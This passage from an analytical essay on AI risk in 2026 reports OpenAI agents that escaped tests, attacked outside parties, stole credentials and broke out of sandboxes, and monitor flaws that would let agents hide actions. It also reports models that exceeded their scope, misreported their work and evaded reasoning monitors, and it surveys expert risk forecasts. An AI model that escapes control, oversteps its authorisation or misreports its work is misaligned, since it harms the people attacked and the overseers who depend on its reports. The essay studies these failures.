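It is harder to say whether commercial haste was to blame. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, attributes the attack to a company culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's admission, reported in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. But the lack of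 monitoring could reflect haste, cost, poor communication or misplaced confidence. METR and Redwood could not settle the matter because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked.

Such an accident can happen without commercial pressure. AISI, a public body with no model to sell, had to pause its own riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people. Competition might still make accidents more frequent. Finding out would require internal documents that show whether staff asked for more monitoring and managers turned them down to save time.

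Part of the disagreement is over what counts as deployment. People who locate the danger in deployment can reply that OpenAI had deployed the model internally, since it was running many copies on a network that other teams used. This definition makes their claim much weaker, because the step from capability to harm took days and only OpenAI's staff could have intervened. Still, the model became dangerous only when OpenAI gave it tools, a shared network and a great deal of computing power. Rules that apply only from public release would have come too late, but rules about how developers run their models internally could have helped.

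### Learning from one failure to the next

Even by Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, developers can still learn from a failure like the July attack. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolation, more monitoring and training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, the test that set off the 27 June alarm might have ended the same day.

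The repairs were incomplete. On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. It then told teams of agents to try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This finding offers some reassurance about careless agents, but much less about determined ones.

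OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, and announced this three weeks later. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood published a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found several more weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

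It is far better to discover flaws through deliberate testing than after they have harmed someone. Still, somebody found more flaws after each round of repairs between July and October. If the next generation of models is much better at finding flaws, the agents OpenAI uses to look for them will be too. The outcome will then depend on whether the company uses its best model to search for flaws before it uses that model in training.

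### How long will a company wait?

Economic models of racing predict that a developer will not hold back alone, since it would lose ground while the danger from its rivals continued. Anthropic's policy change of 24 February 2026 closely matches this prediction. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the new version of its policy removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

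There is a reasonable argument for the change, since one careful company acting alone achieves far less than a common rule in Gan's model, and a safety-minded developer that falls behind loses influence over the others. But if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, only a clear leader would ever have to stop, and there may be no clear leader when the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changes hands every seven weeks.

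Five months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it meant to release. It also moved staff to security work and postponed its largest planned training run, which *Path to Astra* says it restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's reasons were the July attack and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so a capability threshold played some part. It described the setback to its research as significant.

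These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the prediction, that no company under competitive pressure ever stops. They are weaker evidence against a moderate version, because both companies acted after an accident had become public or was about to, when carrying on might have lost them customers and led to lawsuits. They were also repairing their test environments at about the same time, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by stopping alone.

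The pauses were also short. OpenAI says the September pause lasted 11 days, which is consistent with it starting on the day the agent escaped. California counts five days from the public announcement on 25 September, according to Infobae. Even 11 days is less than a quarter of the time a developer typically spends at the top of the Epoch index. A six-month pause, long enough to redesign a training method, would be a much harder test of whether a company is willing to give up its position.

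OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, which was a more expensive choice. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes fierce competition with Anthropic for business customers, so OpenAI had a strong reason to ship. But an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and in Tsoy's model, competition can improve safety where customers notice such faults. The decision therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a danger that its customers would never notice.

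The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, about seven weeks later and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault close to one of those that had held back GPT-6.1. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI relies on the same kind of monitor to prevent a repeat of what happened in July.

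This does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than either of the released models. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has released to the public after judging that it had reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement. The company says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. The threshold determined how OpenAI released the model, but a different problem had caused the delay.

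### Calls to slow down together

Many leaders of these companies say they would prefer a slower race. Dario Amodei's 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg instead implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

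Each company's promises are more informative than its praise. A developer can admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do the same, because this barely slows it down. Deliberately slowing development would set it back much more, and no company offered to do that first. We would expect this from companies that would hold back if they could rely on their rivals, but also from companies that merely wanted to sound responsible. It would take an enforceable offer to slow down to distinguish the two.

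OpenAI has begun to keep its promise. In November it announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine its internal systems, including unfinished models, training data and monitoring. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Fudenberg and Koh want evaluators to expose a secret race, and evaluators would be much less useful for that if they saw only what a company had agreed to show them.

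On 29 September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. KPBS notes that it is not binding. Because the companies signed together, they might have accepted a limit on the speed of development without losing ground to each other, but the accord doesn't include one. Competition is one possible reason. However, President Trump had said days earlier that the country would not be "putting on brakes", so a speed limit was probably never on offer.

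Courts can impose costs on a company even if it has made no commitments. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition, and asked for damages and changes to how it tests models. According to Infobae, the state argues that outside platforms and users should not have to pay to contain attacks by a developer's agents. If the court accepted that argument, OpenAI would have to account for losses that it can now ignore. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. If California won and pursued only OpenAI, the company's rivals would gain an advantage without becoming any safer. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had also been examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

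The suit is a useful test of the theory that AI companies will capture their regulators. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, and fifteen states had already joined in demanding information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Financial dependence has evidently not stopped these governments from acting so far, though it may influence them more when they have to choose a remedy.

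### Who decides what a model may do?

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, disagreed about how the department could use Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give way. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

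Anthropic sued over the measures. In March a federal judge in California provisionally blocked them, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

In the same week as the refusal, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause building models, because a pause would have put it behind its rivals. It kept a limit on how its models could be used and lost a large customer as a result. Competition therefore did not eliminate every kind of restraint, but it may have made the remaining restraint less effective, because the department could turn to another supplier. OpenAI said that its agreement contained similar limits. If OpenAI enforces them, the dispute changed who supplies the department more than it changed how the department can use AI.

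The case divides people who all worry about concentrated control. If Anthropic had been the only possible supplier, its refusal would have given a private company a veto over an elected government. Having several suppliers prevents that. But if a government can punish a company for refusing, and not just take its business elsewhere, it can put pressure on every supplier at once, and having several no longer offers protection. Davidson and his co-authors' worry about coups applies here, because an army whose AI systems accept every order has fewer points at which an order might be refused.

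Neither objection depended on Claude crossing a capability threshold. Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so the danger came from giving a model more authority than its abilities justified. Surveillance is different because existing models can already sort through records that no government could afford to pay people to read. In both cases the harm would come from how the model was used, and testing it before release could not have settled who should be allowed to decide.

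### Incidents that stay out of sight

Companies decide most of what the public learns about their failures. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and Infobae reports that only 27 of these cases were public. If both figures are correct, the public record covers about a third of the company's known cases. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. It points to its technical report and a separate report by METR and Redwood, and it has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. No court has yet examined California's claims.

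Companies have discovered these incidents through luck or by following another company's example. OpenAI traced the July attack to itself after the victim had gone public, and Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had disclosed its role. A developer that never searches has nothing to report, so ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would make the least attentive ones look safest.

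Anthropic's review is unusual in reporting how many tests had no break-in. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins. This figure is rough because four of the six runs came from one scenario with an unlucky choice of name. A developer with different tests could have a rate ten times higher or lower. Without such figures, a rise in incidents could mean that models are behaving worse, that companies are running more agents or that monitors are detecting a larger share of incidents. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since July, so its count may well rise even if its agents behave better.

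Outside investigators can correct some of this, but they have had little time and limited freedom. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of three people who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They were not paid, and they say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the report. But OpenAI chose the period they could study, which ended on 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own network continued after 13 July.

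METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. A log would be much more useful if it also counted the runs without incidents. A company that published its log voluntarily would give lawyers and rivals a list of its failures while its competitors kept theirs private, so regulators would probably have to require all companies to publish at the same time.

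## Surveys of experts and forecasters

The incidents of 2026 were too few and too small to show which route to catastrophe is most likely, so the expectations of people who study AI are worth knowing. Most surveys of them cover when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked how the danger would come about. They collected the answers in August 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so the results are out of date, but nobody seems to have asked a similar group the same question since.

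### Five scenarios and "other"

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. The scenarios were a single hostile system that suddenly becomes superintelligent, the two kinds of failure that Christiano described in 2019, a war that AI helped to bring about, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate for each was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent.

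These are conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one thing if another has happened. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of any AI catastrophe, and a 12 per cent chance that misuse would be the cause, sees a 1.2 per cent chance of catastrophe through misuse. The result depends heavily on the first number, and respondents' estimates of it ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Someone who answers 0.1 per cent and attributes 70 per cent of that risk to misuse sees a 0.07 per cent chance of catastrophe through misuse. Someone who answers 50 per cent and attributes only a tenth to misuse sees a 5 per cent chance, about 70 times as high.

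Respondents also disagreed strongly, despite the similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, and 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10 per cent each. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the sudden-superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that respondents may have come to expect some other catastrophe first, so the drop may not mean that they moved away from the threshold view.

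The survey was a poor test of the market view, because concentration of power was not one of the five scenarios. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent might have counted as misuse or as "other". Respondents were also unsure what counted as an AI catastrophe. Clarke and colleagues meant the term to include, for example, a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have prevented, but did not make this clear. Finally, respondents were slightly more worried about the dangers closest to their own field: war and misuse for those in policy, and systems that pursue the wrong goals for those in technical work.

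### Twenty-four risks

The closest successor is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which used the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the study's experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

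| Risk | Average estimate with no new precautions | 95% range | Average with cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 17–26% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15–28% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and its benefits | 18.0% | 12–25% | 11% |
| Racing between developers or states | 16.6% | 12–22% | 7% |

The estimate for misaligned systems fell from about 17 per cent to 9. The estimates for loss of control, misuse and concentrated power are therefore within a few points of each other, and the ranges in the table overlap so much that their order means little. The estimates can't be added, because one event may belong to several categories. For example, a virus that someone designs with a model's help counts under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

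The two dangers differ more clearly in how much the experts thought precautions could reduce them. On average, they expected precautions to cut the danger from racing by more than half, but the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical fixes do little to change this. The study did not specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

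The five-year horizon tends to lower estimates for gradual harm. Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating damage ends in 2040, so an expert who found it entirely convincing could still give it a low probability by 2030. Overreliance on AI ranked only 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most.

The second ranking also has the advantage that all the experts chose their main worries from the full list, whereas they had estimated severity only for risks in their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 per cent of experts, just ahead of concentrated power at 24 per cent. If the experts had picked three risks at random, 12.5 per cent would have chosen each risk, so even the top choice was picked only about twice as often as expected by chance.

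### Concern is not probability

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys much more broadly, including everyone it can contact who has published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It published the results of its December 2024 survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the shares of researchers who thought various scenarios for the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern.

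| Scenario | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information, such as deepfakes, easier to spread | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
| Growing inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI system has badly set goals | 46% |

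This result does not clearly favour people who worry about how AI is used, because concern reflects both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Deepfakes already exist, so a researcher can be extremely concerned about them without believing that they could end civilisation. In the same survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. A respondent could be more concerned about deepfakes than about a takeover and still think that a takeover accounts for most of the deaths AI is likely to cause.

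A list also prompts people to worry about things they would not have mentioned. Portfolio reports that when a different survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers for their main concern in their own words, only 3 per cent named existential risk. This shows what is on researchers' minds, but most of them could still think the risk is real.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most thought the major risks came from how people use the technology and how it affects society. Yet 64 per cent of the same researchers found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years.

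Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Because the interviews were about that subject, this result is less interesting than the worries the researchers raised most often, which were concentrated power and rapid progress out of public view.

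### Small disasters and large ones

The most likely route to disaster may depend on the size of the disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70 per cent. Both groups most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, with transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon further behind. Infrastructure errors are a danger of deployment and don't require an especially capable model.

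The institute asked experts how the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, would depend on AI progress up to 2030. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI was still only a capable assistant by 2030, and at 10 per cent if it matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical work. This supports the view that capability matters, but it does not separate capability from use, since a system that can do any job better than a person will probably be doing a great many jobs. Asking about two worlds with equally capable AI, one of which used it much less, would have been more informative.

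Experts also estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. They gave the mass-death catastrophe a 5 per cent chance by 2050. Political harm thus seemed much more likely to them than mass death, although the question about democracies did not require AI to cause the change.

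These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the Delphi study's. The institute's experts thought that if a major AI accident happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Given their 62 per cent chance of an accident by 2050, that implies about a 16 per cent chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure, 21.5 per cent by 2030, for dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Part of the gap arises because the Delphi figures are averages, which a few very worried people can pull up, while the institute reports medians. The Delphi study also counted damage to democracy and rights. Its panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, who may be more worried than other experts.

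### Sceptics who did not budge

If the two sides disagreed only because they knew different things, sharing their evidence should bring them closer together. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, and published the study in a journal in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. After weeks of reading and argument, neither side had moved much towards the other.

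The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one.

The sceptics and the worried group agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or in well-being, at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon things could go wrong and whether society would have time to respond. Koçak and colleagues found much the same when they analysed the arguments of podcast guests.

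In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and stole credentials, which was some of the behaviour the evaluators were supposed to look for. Asking the same 22 people again would be an easy way to find out whether a real event changes sceptics' views more than an argument does.

### Who answers, and what they think the question means

The choice of respondents can greatly change a survey's result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave a median estimate between 40 and 60 per cent for extinction or severe loss of power. The median among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent.

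AI Impacts has a good defence against the charge that only worried researchers answer its surveys. Its invitations do not mention risk, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 people who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median answer as everyone else. However, only about one in ten of those invited in 2024 replied, and researchers at frontier developers are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the developers, so the survey may understate how many researchers expect a sudden jump.

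The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. The difference between the two questions does not obviously explain the 56-year gap.

Public polls are even harder to interpret. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, 17 per cent of American adults said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Yet members of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a median probability of 35 per cent for an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, little more than half the experts' figure. Respondents to the Politico poll may have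 understood "moderate risk" differently, with one person taking it to mean 1 per cent and another 40 per cent. The poll also set no date, and began the day after Amodei published his call for a slower pace. Its questions did not cover how AI would destroy humanity, so the results don't show which route the public fears.

### What the guesses are worth

Experts have a poor record of predicting AI progress, and superforecasters have sometimes done worse. In a 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

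A wrong forecast of AI progress can distort an estimate of harm even when the reasoning about the danger is sound. Suppose a forecaster accepts the institute's medians of 2 per cent for slow progress and 10 per cent for rapid progress, leaving aside anything in between. If she gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, her overall estimate is 3.6 per cent. If the right figure was 60 per cent, her estimate should have been 6.8 per cent.

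Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached it independently. A hundred people who have read the same three papers may add little to those papers, and members of a Delphi panel see each other's answers by design. Disagreement is more informative when both sides have studied the same arguments at length, as Rosenberg's participants had, because it suggests that the existing evidence is too weak to settle the question.

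By the median estimates from 2020, a government that completely prevented the most likely of the five named scenarios would have removed only about an eighth of the danger, which is a reason not to focus solely on one scenario.
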